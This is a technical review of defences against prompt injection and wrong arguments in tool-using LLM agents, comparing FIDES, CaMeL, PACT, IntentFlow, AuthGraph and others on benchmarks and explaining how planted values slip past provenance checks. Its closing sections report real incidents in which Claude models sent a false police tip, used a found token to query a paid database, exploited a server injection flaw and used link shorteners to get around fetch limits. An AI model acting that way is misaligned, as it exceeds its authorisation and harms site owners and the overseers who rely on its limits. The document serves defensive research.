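Refusing everything by default exposes a missing rule, since the agent can't use the tool and somebody will ask why, but it doesn't help when an existing rule lacks a condition. For example, a short Cedar rule from AWS permits any caller to refund any amount below 1,000. The rule is valid, and no validator can detect that the shop also meant to check who owned the order.

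Yu and colleagues found missing rules when they audited the hand-written set they used to count violations. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check 160 calls, and compared its verdicts with the results of the hand-written rules on the same clauses. The two differed on 77 calls. The model was wrong about the facts in 30 of these, and the policy could be read either way in 43. Only three were violations that the hand-written rules had missed, and one case was unresolved. The missed violations involved a refund to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself.

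When Yu and colleagues added rules for these two situations, the measured violation rate under the compiled retail rules rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The compiler had missed the same two clauses as the people who wrote rules. Both sets of rules also wrongly refused some cabin upgrades that the airline's policy permits, so comparing them couldn't reveal that mistake. Replaying old conversations wouldn't have found the missing rules, because it counts only refusals.

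An easier check is to list the parts of the policy that have no rule. The compiler proposed rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 in the retailer's. Since each NOMOS rule stores the policy sentence it enforces, someone can go through the remaining sentences and decide which ones need a rule.

Missing conditions are harder to catch in a policy made for a single task, because usually nobody reads it. Progent alerts the approver when a policy expands, but by default it doesn't have anyone check whether the first version was already too broad. Tiffany and colleagues gave an adversarial agent the policy and an attacker's goal, and had it search for a permitted way to reach that goal. Developers could use the same method to find missing conditions before release, though they would first have to think of the attackers' goals.

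CapLite's gaps are most likely to be in how it classifies tools and arguments. Its word lists classified all 74 AgentDojo tools correctly, but they put 17 arguments that a model had independently labelled as authority-bearing into the less strictly checked groups for dates, times and fixed options. The lists could also misclassify a new tool. One called `check_out`, with the description "Check out the customer's basket", would probably count as read-only, because "check" is on the list of reading verbs. The agent could then place orders while it was supposedly just gathering information. A developer can catch this by reviewing the classification whenever the shop adds a tool.

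## Checking where a value came from and whether the user asked for it

CapLite accepts a recipient only if the address appears in the user's request, which is a simple check on where the value came from. Other defences record each value's source, called its provenance, and apply different rules to different sources.

In the earlier example of an agent that e-mails a summary of a web page to the user's boss, only the body of the e-mail should come from the page. A rule that checks only the address may not enforce this, because an address planted in the page can look ordinary and may even belong to a colleague. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, points out that a flat log can show that an agent fetched a page and later called the e-mail tool, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

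Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of who gave authority to whom and where content came from. The e-mail call needs both records. The user's authority covers sending a message to the boss, but the page has no authority to send anything.

### Labels that travel with the data

FIDES, a defence from Microsoft, is based on information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s for tracking data through a program. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can list the people who may read it. If *z* is made from *x* and *y*, its label is

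ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

where ⊔ gives the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. A text that draws on the user's request and a web page is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

This rule makes an agent much less useful when a language model does the combining. Software can't reliably determine which parts of its input influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. After the agent opens one untrusted e-mail, every call it writes is untrusted, and a rule that important calls must be trusted will block every important call. Costa and colleagues added such rules to an ordinary GPT-4o agent and ran it on AgentDojo. The agent completed 37.5% of the banking tasks and 20.0% of the Slack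 tasks, down from 98.8% and 93.3% without the rules.

FIDES reduces the problem by hiding untrusted data from the model that plans the work. It stores the web page in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the agent needs a summary, the planning model passes the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable. The planning model can then write a call that sends this variable to the boss without reading the page. The recipient stays trusted because it comes from the user's request. The body is untrusted, but a developer can allow that while still requiring a trusted recipient.

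Sometimes the next step depends on what the untrusted text contains, for example when the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an e-mail requests a meeting. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and show it to the planning model. An answer that short can't carry an instruction, so the developer may choose to trust it for this purpose. The e-mail's author can still influence the answer.

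In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules and none against FIDES with its rules in force. Costa and colleagues made these counts themselves, after removing cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES completed between 41.0% and 59.0% of the tasks in each of the four settings, averaging about 50%, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. It did better with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which made fewer mistakes with the variables.

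The test favoured FIDES because Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. Their rules also required only the decision to call the tool to be trusted, not the arguments, so a doctored bill that changed an account number inside a variable could have passed. The result is therefore good evidence that hiding text protects the plan, but much weaker evidence that it protects a particular argument.

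Microsoft has since released FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and announced the release in May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES gives each tool result the most restrictive label among the tool's inputs, then checks each call and blocks it, asks for approval or lets it run.

### CaMeL and the value inside the plan

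CaMeL, the Google DeepMind defence that Xu and colleagues included in their comparison, fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a Python function written by the developer allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their tags.

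Suppose the program reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's e-mail address in the messages, and sends Bob a note. A planted message can't add a step, because the program is already written, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The tags are meant to handle this case. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and information flow, gives a similar example in which an address extracted from an untrusted e-mail remains untrusted when the program passes it to the mail tool, so the developer's rule can block the call.

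The rule also blocks the call when the address really is Bob's, because the tag records only where the address came from. This is one reason CaMeL fails to complete some legitimate tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Its rules blocked at least 17 of the others. In at least 22 more, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planning model might fix.

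Refusals can also come late, after the agent has done most of the work. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the program before it runs and can have the model repair it. It could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. Most of the rest depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can read a shared file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests replacing Python with a purpose-built language, because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to tell in advance where data will go.

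### One decision for two arguments

Fan and colleagues built a defence called PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts) around the difference between authority-bearing and content arguments. Each tool has a contract that assigns a role to every argument and sets the minimum trust for it. PACT orders sources from most to least trusted:

constants set by the software > the user > tool output > external content.

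When the agent combines values, PACT merges their sets of sources *O* and takes the lower of their trust levels *τ*:

*O* = *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂, *τ* = min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂).

An e-mail body that contains the user's greeting and a summary of the page therefore has two sources and the trust level of external content. Before the call runs, PACT checks every argument value *v*<sub>*i*</sub> against two conditions,

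*τ*(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≥ *τ*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>min</sup> and *O*(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>) ∩ *F*<sub>*i*</sub> = ∅,

where *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set of sources that the contract forbids for that argument. The contract can also attach further obligations, such as a required confirmation. If any argument fails, PACT blocks the call, unless the contract names a trusted procedure that can certify the value for that role. A certificate doesn't erase the value's sources.

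PACT keeps the list of sources because a value's trust level can rise as tools process it. If an internal tool reformats text from a web page, the result may count as tool output, which ranks above external content. The web page stays on the list, so a rule that forbids that source still applies. When Fan and colleagues removed this memory of earlier steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked dropped from 100% to 80%.

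Comparing two calls to `send_email(recipient, body)` shows why the recipient and the body need separate trust thresholds. In this example, external content has trust 0, tool output 1, the user 2 and software constants 3.

| Call | Source of recipient | Source of body | Lowest trust in the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the user wanted | User (2) | Web page (0) | 0 |
| The attack | Web page (0) | Web page (0) | 0 |

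A monitor with one threshold *θ* for the whole call allows a call only if the lowest trust among its arguments is at least *θ*. The lowest trust is 0 for both calls. If *θ* is 0, the monitor allows both, including the attack. If *θ* is higher, it blocks both and the boss gets no summary. No single threshold can therefore separate the two calls, but thresholds of 2 for the recipient and 0 for the body allow the wanted call and block the attack, which completes the proof.

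This is the same kind of argument as the one about the two $149 refunds. It applies to any monitor that reduces the call to one trust level, but not to every system Fan and colleagues compare PACT with. FIDES and CaMeL can check individual arguments, although Fan and colleagues describe them as making decisions about whole calls. Costa and colleagues explicitly allow a FIDES rule that requires a trusted recipient and accepts an untrusted message, and CaMeL's rule for changing a password tests only the password argument. PACT's addition is a standard set of roles, with software that assigns them to a new tool's arguments so that nobody has to write each rule by hand.

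### PACT's results

Fan and colleagues first tried PACT on 17 small scenarios involving e-mail, files, code, calendars and other tools, and supplied the correct provenance. Judging by the error counts, nine scenarios were legitimate calls and eight were attacks. PACT decided all 17 correctly. They also tested simplified re-implementations of CaMeL and FIDES. The CaMeL version blocked every attack but allowed only three of the legitimate calls, while the FIDES version allowed six of the legitimate calls and blocked three of the attacks. The scenarios were built around the distinction that PACT enforces, so a perfect score with correct labels mostly confirms that the code follows the rule.

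They then ran PACT on AgentDojo with five models and automatic labelling. They used all 97 user tasks and 27 attackers' goals.

| Model | Attacks resisted without a defence | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed with PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 26 of 27 | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26 of 27 | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 of 27 | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |
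| Qwen-plus | 24 of 27 | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-turbo | 25 of 27 | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

In the headline result, PACT stopped every attack on the first three models and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. Fan and colleagues call these three models the strongest, although Qwen-plus completed more tasks than any of them when no defence was used.

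The evidence for the security part of this result is weak. The undefended models already resisted 88.9% to 96.3% of the attacks, so PACT had only one to three attacks left to stop on each model. Even a perfect score on 27 attacks is statistically compatible with a true blocking rate of about 88%. For Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper's text gives PACT's blocking rate as 96.3%, but its table gives 100%, a difference of one attack. The lower figure is probably right for Qwen-turbo, because a separate experiment in the paper with the same task completion rate (18.6%) also lists 96.3%.

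InjecAgent is better evidence of security because it is a larger collection of attacks. PACT and CaMeL both blocked all 1,598 of its attack calls, so the case for PACT over CaMeL depends on how many legitimate tasks each completes.

That comparison depends on how researchers set CaMeL up. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, and it completed 48% of the tasks, slightly more than PACT did in Fan and colleagues' runs. The raw figures aren't directly comparable, because Wang, Li and Tian's undefended agent also did better, completing 73%. CaMeL completed 66% as many tasks as the undefended agent in their runs and 52% as many in Fan and colleagues' runs, where PACT completed 78% as many. PACT may well have an advantage, but it is probably smaller than 16 points.

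On every model in Fan and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, at least as many attacks succeeded with FIDES as with no defence. Costa and colleagues, however, found that FIDES stopped every attack. The version Fan and colleagues tested can't have enforced comparable rules, so their results are weak evidence about FIDES.

PACT also has to infer each argument's role and the provenance of its value. It infers the role from names and descriptions in the schema, and the provenance by looking for matches in earlier messages and tool results. A language model classifies the rest. On 20 real MCP tools, this process labeled 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the provenance correctly.

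An error can make PACT too strict or too lenient. It blocks a legitimate message if it mistakes the e-mail body for a recipient, but if it trusts a web page too much, the page may be able to choose the recipient. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by corrupting the role labels. With half of the labels changed at random and some extra safeguards on, PACT still stopped 88% of attacks. When they relabelled every target as content, it stopped only 40%. A systematic mistake, such as never recognising a particular kind of destination, is therefore worse than a larger number of scattered ones.

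A developer can correct the labels by hand. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, preparing the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks among 280 calls and none of the legitimate calls. The trial was small, but 75 minutes is not much time for a company that uses the same tools every day.

### The wrong colleague from the right directory

A provenance rule can accept the wrong value even when the value's source is labeled correctly. Suppose a user writes, "Send the Q3 summary to my manager", and the agent looks up the address in the company directory. The directory lists the manager's address, but the model picks the legal team's. No attacker is involved, and the directory is a trusted source, so the rule accepts the address.

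*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a value as trusted-but-unauthorised when it comes from a trusted source but the user has not authorised it. Such a value can come from an outdated directory, an old e-mail thread or a document that an insider planted. The paper presents IntentFlow, a system that sits between the model and its tools and requires both that the value's source be acceptable and that the user have authorised the value itself.

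IntentFlow first turns the user's request into an intent contract. GPT-4o-mini extracts the action and the expected recipient, file, date or other details, and code cleans up the result. A hand-made directory of aliases translates "my manager" into an address, and a similar registry covers the names of endpoints, the network addresses the agent sends queries to. When the model proposes a call, IntentFlow converts each value to a standard form, traces its source and compares it with the contract. An authority-bearing value passes if it matches the contract or appears word for word in the request. Values that supply content may instead come from documents. If the call passes, IntentFlow stores a fingerprint of it and checks the call against that fingerprint just before execution, to catch any change to the arguments.

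IntentFlow differs from CapLite mainly in having a directory of aliases. Without one, CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm the manager's address. But IntentFlow relies on that directory being correct. If "my manager" still points to somebody who left the team last month, IntentFlow will authorise the wrong address.

Ameur and colleagues generated 200 attacks on four tools, which send e-mail, create calendar events, write files and query databases. Each attack had a matching legitimate task.

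| Defence | Attacks carried out | Legitimate tasks executed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | 200 (100%) | 100% |
| Provenance alone | 101 (50.5%) | 100% |
| CaMeL-style check | 74 (37.0%) | 100% |
| Progent-style check | 36 (18.0%) | 93% |
| IntentFlow | 24 (12.0%) | 100% |

The allowlist stopped none of the attacks because they all used permitted tools. IntentFlow's 12.0% is easier to interpret when the attacks are grouped by the argument they changed.

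| Argument changed | Attacks | Carried out against IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, participants, file path or endpoint | 126 | 0 |
| Attachment | 8 | 0 |
| Database query | 34 | 0 |
| Event date | 8 | 0 |
| E-mail subject, event description or file content | 24 | 24 |

IntentFlow stopped every attack in the first four rows and none in the last, where it allows text from documents. The 12.0% is the share of these content attacks in the benchmark, so doubling that share would double the figure. Two further versions of the benchmark also gave 12.0% because the generator produces the same number of content attacks each time.

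Comparing the values with the user's intent was enough to stop the 126 attacks in the first row of the breakdown. A separate analysis of query syntax stopped the 34 database attacks. Provenance checks were responsible for stopping at most the 16 attacks on attachments and dates, so they add little when the intent contract is right. They become more useful when the contract is incomplete or wrong, but this experiment didn't test that because Ameur and colleagues supplied the correct contracts.

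A second set of 50 attacks used values that came from a trusted source but that the user hadn't authorised for the task. In 15 the agent had the wrong recipient, and the rest involved endpoints, file paths, meeting participants, or a value that was right for a different request. Checking provenance alone let all 50 attacks through. IntentFlow blocked them all and executed all 50 legitimate tasks. A CaMeL-style check also blocked every attack, but it refused 16 legitimate tasks because it required each value to appear word for word in the request, and the user had written something like "my manager".

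These results follow closely from the set-up. Every document in the second set was trusted, so a provenance check had no basis for refusing anything, and IntentFlow's contract contained the right answer. The experiment convincingly shows that provenance checks can't catch this error, but it can't show how often agents choose the wrong colleague or how often IntentFlow would detect the mistake.

### What IntentFlow was given

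In the controlled tests, Ameur and colleagues supplied the correct intent for each request, the correct role for each argument and a label for each document that contained an injection. A real deployment would have to infer all three. When the team replaced the supplied contracts with ones that GPT-4o-mini extracted from the 400 requests in the main benchmark, none of IntentFlow's decisions changed. They accept that this mostly shows the requests were easy to interpret.

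Argument roles are a bigger concern because automatic inference missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing arguments in a set of 150 arguments from six outside connectors. IntentFlow treats a missed argument as less sensitive and skips the strict comparison. If the same proportion applied to the 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments in the main benchmark, about 35 would have avoided the check that stopped them, though some might still have failed for other reasons. A company can avoid the problem for its own tools by declaring the roles by hand, but an agent that connects to new MCP servers will often encounter tools that nobody has labelled.

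The rival systems were approximations as well. Ameur and colleagues rewrote CaMeL, Progent and others as fixed checks with the language models removed, and they don't claim to show which original system is better. They didn't run PACT. The table is useful for comparing kinds of check, but the 18.0% in the Progent row is the result for the rewritten version, not the original system.

IntentFlow accepts any value that appears in the user's request, even as a fragment, so part of an address passes, and so does a file that the user mentioned only as something to read. If the user writes, "Use budget.xlsx to prepare a report", the agent could overwrite `budget.xlsx` because the name is in the request, even though the user only meant the agent to read it.

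Two smaller tests used less favorable conditions. In one, Ameur and colleagues wrote 42 attacks with knowledge of how IntentFlow works. Four succeeded, all by hiding an attacker's address or instruction in a content field. They had designed the stricter version of IntentFlow with these types of attack in mind, so new types might succeed more often. In the other test, GPT-4o-mini chose the calls itself. It proposed a corrupted call in 17 of 110 attacked tasks. IntentFlow stopped all 17 and let 48 of 50 legitimate tasks run. The intent and injection labels were again supplied.

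### Authorising a source instead of a value

Users often can't name the value they want. A user who asks an agent to book a flight to a conference doesn't know the flight's code, so the code can't appear in the request or in a contract made from it. IntentFlow would have to refuse the booking or ask the user.

AuthGraph, a defence proposed by Wang, Li and Tian, deals with this by authorising a source. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so nothing the agent reads later can influence it. The model lists the expected calls and specifies where each security-critical argument may come from. For the booking tool, the flight code must come from the results of the flight search. If a hotel listing contains a planted flight code and the agent uses it, AuthGraph searches the flight results, doesn't find the code and blocks the booking. A defence that treats all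 tool results alike would miss the planted code, because the task needs both the flight search and the hotel search.

AuthGraph first looks for an exact text match. If that fails, for example because the value is a paraphrase, it asks a language model to judge whether the value came from the permitted source. This makes AuthGraph more flexible than PACT or CaMeL, but the final decision sometimes depends on a model that reads untrusted text. AuthGraph can also extend its plan during a task such as replying to urgent e-mails, but only with tools from a list fixed at the start.

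On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1% and completed 76% of tasks, compared with 79% for the undefended agent. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on argument sources, the attack success rate rose to 18%, so that check accounts for a large part of the reduction. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, AuthGraph completed 51% of tasks, compared with 53% for the undefended agent, and had a 2% attack success rate. CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks, probably because its plan can't adapt to what the agent finds.

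Checking where a value came from doesn't catch a wrong value from a permitted source. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker alters the flight search itself, the false code passes because it comes from the right place. The company directory raises the same problem without an attacker. If AuthGraph authorises the directory as the source of the recipient, it accepts the legal team's address as well as the manager's. Ameur and colleagues make this argument but didn't run AuthGraph, and AuthGraph's planning model might have written a narrower rule.

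For the shop, the choice between the two methods depends on what the customer writes. If the customer writes "Refund order 471047", IntentFlow's comparison would reject any other order. If the customer writes "Refund the lamp", there is no order number to compare. A source rule can require the number to come from the customer's own order history, which excludes the neighbour's order but not the customer's other order. Choosing between the customer's two orders requires matching "lamp" to the right number. Code can do this if the order history lists only one lamp. If it lists two, the customer has to decide.

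### Asking the user about a value

Ameur and colleagues measured what happens when IntentFlow can't resolve a value, using 30 attacks and 30 legitimate requests involving endpoints. The strict version blocked all the attacks but executed only 14 of the legitimate requests. A looser version, which let unresolved cases through, admitted five attacks and executed no more legitimate requests. When IntentFlow asked the user instead, it executed 28 of the legitimate requests and admitted no attacks.

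For the last result, the researchers counted each confirmation request as approved if the call was legitimate and rejected if it was an attack. Real users would have to tell the two apart. In the set of 50 trusted-but-unauthorised values, the version that asks the user sent 40 of the attacks for confirmation. If users wrongly approved one in ten of those, four would succeed, and the attack success rate would be 8% instead of zero. People might approve a value like the address of their own company's legal team without much thought.

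People might answer more carefully if agents asked them fewer questions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how many approvals agents needed on AgentDojo in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES needed 18.8, because it asked only when a call broke a rule about labels. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and also tells the planning model what the rules are, so that the model can avoid breaking them. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asked. As in the IntentFlow tests, the researchers assumed people would approve the right calls and stop the harmful ones.

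Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once instead of approving each call that depends on it. If an e-mail lists ten tasks, the user can mark the whole e-mail as trusted, and the agent then carries out all ten without asking about each one. Much more then depends on that single answer. If somebody has added an eleventh task to the list and the user doesn't notice, the agent will treat it as trusted too, whereas separate approvals would have shown it to the user on its own.

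Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. The same reasoning applies to endorsing a long document that names recipients or bank accounts, so it seems safer to ask the user to approve each call that uses them. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the approval request show where the data came from, and the labels could supply this. A user who asked for "my manager" and sees the legal team's address, with the company directory as its source, at least has enough information to spot the mistake.

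## Harmful calls with no attacker

An agent may send a summary to the legal team instead of the user's manager by mistake. A defence against planted instructions will not catch this error, because no instructions were planted.

### How a model arrives at a wrong value

Sometimes the model makes up an argument's value. If a tool needs an order number and the conversation doesn't contain one, the most likely next text is still something that looks like an order number. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. One of them, on a test called NoisyToolBench, found that models given vague instructions tended to fill in missing parameters with plausible values instead of asking. Strict decoding can make this worse when it doesn't let the model omit the field.

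Checking that a value exists would catch most invented order numbers, but it works less well for values with common names. A model that has to guess a branch will probably guess `main`, and nearly every project has a branch with that name, so a wrong guess would usually pass the check.

A value can also become wrong after the model reads it but before the model uses it, for example because the customer has moved on to a different order. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) cites earlier work on the FuncBenchGen benchmark, in which models kept passing stale or incorrect values from one call to the next even though every call was correctly formed.

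A call's scope is often too wide because the model left out an argument. Redis, a data store, has a command that saves a value and takes an optional expiry time. When Karumuri and colleagues had a model write Redis calls, it frequently omitted the expiry even though the scenario implied temporary storage. The call is still valid without an expiry, but the data stays until somebody removes it. A refund tool with an optional `item` field would have the same weakness if an empty field meant refunding the whole order.

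The model may also mistake a live system for a test system. A disk identifier or web address usually looks the same in both, so the model has to infer which one it is dealing with from clues such as a folder name or the wording of the task.

### What the 42% in Agent Seer measures

Agent Seer, which Karumuri and colleagues built at Apple, produces test material for other people's agents. It gives a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, only the descriptions of an MCP server's tools. The model writes a user's request, the calls that would fulfil it, and made-up results for those calls. If the scenario has enough substance, the model also splits it into several turns of conversation. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades the calls. Only 42% of the records had fully correct arguments, but no agent ran, so this figure does not measure how often agents get calls wrong.

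A record is one graded turn. The team generated 337 scenarios for seven servers, and 54 of them yielded an extra record for a follow-up turn, for a total of 391 records. The 42% measures how often another model judged the argument values correct when a small model had generated both the request and the calls. Some of the errors may come from the method, because the pipeline generates each result separately, and an identifier in one may not match the next.

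The kinds of error are more informative than the rate. The model chose fully suitable tools in 77% of records and invented a tool in only 3 of 893 calls. The most common fault in the arguments was a wrong value (223 records), followed by irrelevant arguments (44). Karumuri and colleagues say they counted each faulty record only under its weakest point, but the six counts add up to 360 and only about 227 records had faulty arguments. Records with tied scores were probably counted more than once, because the judge was told to lower the scores for type, format and relevance whenever a value was wrong. Wrong values are the most common fault however the counts are interpreted, and they were also the most common when a model from a different company, Alibaba's Qwen, graded the same records.

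The errors clustered in tools with many parameters. Tools on the Git server averaged 11.2 parameters, 95% of them optional. One parameter, `ref`, appeared in seven tools with different meanings, such as where to start the history or which version to compare against. Git had the lowest average argument score of the seven servers. Across 222 tools, those with more parameters tended to have lower overall scores for tool use, though the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.29). This evidence is modest because it comes from one generating model and seven servers, but it favours narrow tools that leave the model fewer values to fill in.

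### How an early mistake spreads

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran models and measured how one bad call affects later ones. In their main tasks, each tool uses a hidden formula to turn one number into another. The model must choose the next tool based on whether the result is odd or even, then pass the result to that tool. A wrong choice produces a wrong number, which then determines the next choice.

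The team tested the models under two conditions. In one, they supplied a correct history before every step, and in the other they let the model continue from its own earlier calls. If *p* is the share of correct calls with the correct history and *g* the share with the model's own history, the loss from earlier mistakes is

*L* = 1 − *g*/*p*.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the most data, were as follows.

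| Calls in the chain | Correct with correct history (*p*) | Correct with own history (*g*) | Loss (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% |

This is a small model, and larger ones did much better. Llama-3.3-70B lost 19% at six calls, and Qwen3.6-27B made no mistakes in 298 steps. But even a reliable model is more likely to make a mistake as the chain gets longer. If each call is right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of 20 calls without a mistake is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

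In the study, all 389 mistakes that models made with a correct history were wrong choices of tool, and every number they copied was right. Values went wrong later because the model had already chosen a wrong tool, so the study is not evidence that models miscopy values.

Part of the result also comes from the scoring, which counted a step as correct only if it matched a single expected answer. After a mistake, the model no longer had the number needed to reach that answer and couldn't recover it, so all 869 steps that followed a mistake counted as wrong. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the stored outputs, giving credit when the model continued correctly from whatever number it had. By that measure, an earlier mistake cut accuracy by about 15% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% for another small model, ALLaM-2-7B, with wide margins of error.

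The second measure is fairer to the model, but the first is closer to what a customer would experience. For example, an agent might look up the wrong customer and then correctly refund that customer's latest order. The refund is consistent with the lookup, but the money goes to the wrong person.

### What the reviews add

Albayaydh and colleagues find that agents have become fairly good at choosing a function in a single step but perform worse when a task requires them to keep track of facts over several turns. ToolScan, one of the classifications they review, lists seven types of tool error. Three concern arguments: wrong names, wrong types and wrong values. A strict schema catches the first two. Some of the reviewed papers date from 2023, so their error rates don't show how often current models make these mistakes.

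Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cover 40 benchmarks. They call wrong arguments, such as the wrong recipient for an e-mail or the wrong account for a transfer, the most common failure when an agent carries out an otherwise reasonable plan. They say this when defining the category and give no rate. The nearest figure they cite is from ToolEmu, a 2024 benchmark on which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. That figure describes models that are several generations old and includes failures other than wrong arguments.

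A model's score on another kind of safety test is a poor substitute for a measured rate of wrong arguments. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed (Kendall's *W* was 0.10, where 1 is complete agreement). None of the four benchmarks belonged to the category that includes wrong arguments. Developers who want to know how often an agent picks the wrong account will probably have to measure it on their own tools.

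### Wrong values and wrong decisions

If a customer wants a replacement lamp but gets a refund, correcting the arguments wouldn't help, because the agent should not have called `issue_refund` at all.

The earlier definition of residual risk can express the difference. Let *s* be the situation, *t* the tool and *v* the values in the call, and let *G* again be the set of authorised and harmless cases. The model has chosen a wrong value if

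(*s*, *t*, *v*) ∉ *G*, but (*s*, *t*, *v*′) ∈ *G* for some other *v*′.

The agent has made a wrong decision to act if (*s*, *t*, *v*) ∉ *G* for every *v*. When only the argument is wrong, a rule on arguments can in principle separate *v* from a good value *v*′. When the decision to act is wrong, no value is good, so the rule has to refuse the call altogether, which requires information about the situation that the arguments may not contain.

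### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about the murder.

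Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The website contained no description of the killer. The model was wrong to send a tip at all, since it had witnessed nothing and any tip it wrote would have been false.

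The call broke none of the specific prohibitions in the instructions. Anthropic had barred the model from destructive submissions, logins, new accounts, purchases and giving out personal data, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model left the name and contact fields empty, and the form still accepted the tip. A blocklist allows anything its author didn't think to include. A false homicide tip is arguably destructive, but the model had to make that judgement itself.

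The harm was small, mainly because a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control kept the tip from reaching the police. Police found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in the second week of October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built software that blocked every case in its report in the company's tests. That is a reasonable minimum, though blocking the cases that prompted the software doesn't show how well it will block new ones.

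### Valid tokens and persistent agents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it should have stopped. Most of the behaviour in the report is what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

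While working on a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 found a token in the public dashboard of a state agency. With that token it could query the agency's database without paying a fee, and it did. The query may have been limited to the data the project needed. The database accepted it because the token was valid. This is an example of the gap Surapani and colleagues describe between having a credential and having the authority to use it.

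In another case, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found an injection flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. The agent supplied the harmful value on its own initiative during a legitimate task, whereas developers usually expect injection to come from a hostile outsider. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic considers the practical effects of all these cases minimal and is not aware that any of them touched customer data.

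### Mistaking a live system for a test

According to Anthropic, Claude appears to have written the police tip as example content for its task, without trying to mislead anyone. That explanation fits the task, but the company says its view may change with further analysis. If the explanation is right, Claude treated a live form as part of an exercise.

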